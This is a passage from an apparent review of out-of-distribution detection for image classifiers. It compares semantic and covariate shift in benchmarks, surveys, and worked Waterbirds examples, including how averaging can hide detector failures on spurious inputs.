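The next table shows how many points a detector's AUROC changes, on average, with each additional level of shift. The researchers also generated images in 51 styles because the real photographs vary little in style.

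| Detector | Semantic shift, real images | Covariate shift, real images | Semantic shift, generated images | Covariate shift, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm, based on gradients | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |

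On real images, detection improves as the objects differ more from the training data, but gets slightly worse as the style differs more. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes a new object harder to recognise as new, while an extreme one, such as a papercut, is enough on its own to make the detector reject the image. Detectors may also be recognising that the generated images are generated, since they did better on them even when the semantic shift was small.

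These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that detectors respond more to appearance than to class, because the two experiments measure different things. In ImageNet-OOD, the sketches show known classes, so a low score for them is an error. In the graded benchmark, all the test images are treated as OOD, so any change that lowers their scores counts as better detection. Levels of semantic and covariate shift also have no common unit, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable.

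The benchmark also shows that very new content rarely appears with a very familiar style in a large collection of photographs. The two lowest covariate levels contain 91% of the images with the least semantic shift, but only 1.8% of those with the greatest. OOD images drawn at random from this collection would therefore mostly test both kinds of shift together.

For the boat on the lake, it is unclear whether the lake belongs in the semantic or the covariate part. The covariate texts describe styles and image quality, while the semantic texts are class names, which in ImageNet include "lakeside", so the measure probably treats scenery as semantic content. If so, a boat on a lake would have a smaller measured semantic shift from the training birds than a boat in a car park, because the water is familiar. Anyone deploying a detector also still has to choose the point on the scale at which to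 reject an input.

### Recent surveys and benchmarks

Methods papers such as *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and Regmi's 2026 paper still use the spurious category, but reviews and applied benchmarks from the same years often divide the problem in other ways.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models* (2025), on autonomous driving, distinguishes ordinary traffic, traffic in the rain (covariate shift) and a tiger on the road (semantic shift). The tiger is a new object in a familiar setting, so it fits the definition of spurious OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, also separates covariate from semantic shift, but it includes new attributes of known classes and atypical interactions between objects in semantic shift. A known object can then count as a semantic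 shift, which the label definition rules out.

A spurious OOD input can be described in these terms as semantic shift without covariate shift. The terms do not cover whether the familiar setting was linked to a class in the training data, and Ming and colleagues varied that link.

Other reviews organise detectors by their use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists roles ranging from checking that training data are complete to finding anomalies and semantic shifts during operation. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) treats runtime monitoring, which discards unsafe predictions, as a closely related topic. In medicine, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes both semantic and covariate shifts among the things a detector should find. It counts an image as covariate-shifted if at least one covariate,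 such as the view or the scanning procedure, differs from that of every training image.

### Four inputs under each definition

The table applies the definitions to a bird classifier trained on the original Waterbirds data. The studio's plain backdrop never occurs in training.

| Definition | Boat on water | Cat indoors | Waterbird on land | Waterbird in a studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-class | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
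| Full-spectrum | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Model-specific | Reject | Reject | Accept if labelled correctly | Accept if labelled correctly |
| Runtime verification | Reject | Reject | Unclear | Reject |
| Any semantic or covariate shift | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Graded, if scenery counts as covariate | Large semantic, small covariate | Large semantic, large covariate | Small semantic, small covariate | Small semantic, large covariate |

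Under runtime verification, it is unclear whether the waterbird on land should be flagged, because the two criteria conflict. The training set contains a few such images, so the input has some support, but a standard network often mislabels rare pairings. A detector that measures support might accept the image, while an operator worried about accuracy would want it flagged.

Under all five yes-or-no definitions, a detector should reject the boat and the cat, and the definitions differ only on the waterbirds. Tractable OOD is the only definition in this literature under which missing the boat might not count as a failure, if the background was strongly linked to the label. The argument for including spurious inputs therefore depends on whether the other inputs would reveal the same failure, not on which of the five definitions one prefers.

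Two hypothetical detectors show that they would not. One rejects any input with an unfamiliar setting, and the other rejects an input only if it has neither a bird nor a familiar setting.

| Detector | Boat on water | Cat indoors | Waterbird on land | Waterbird in a studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects unfamiliar settings | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Rejects only if bird and familiar setting are both missing | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |

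A full-spectrum test counts the first detector's rejection of the waterbird in the studio as an error. Under runtime verification that rejection is correct, and only the boat reveals the detector's flaw. The second detector fails a full-spectrum test only on the boat. Tests of new-class and model-specific detection must include the boat for the same reason, as long as the classifier labels both waterbirds correctly.

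Including such inputs isn't enough if averaging hides the results on them. Averly and Chao average their main new-class results over eight datasets and give the separate figures in a supplement. If a detector accepted 20% of the inputs in each of seven datasets and 75% of the boats in an eighth, the average acceptance rate would be 27%.
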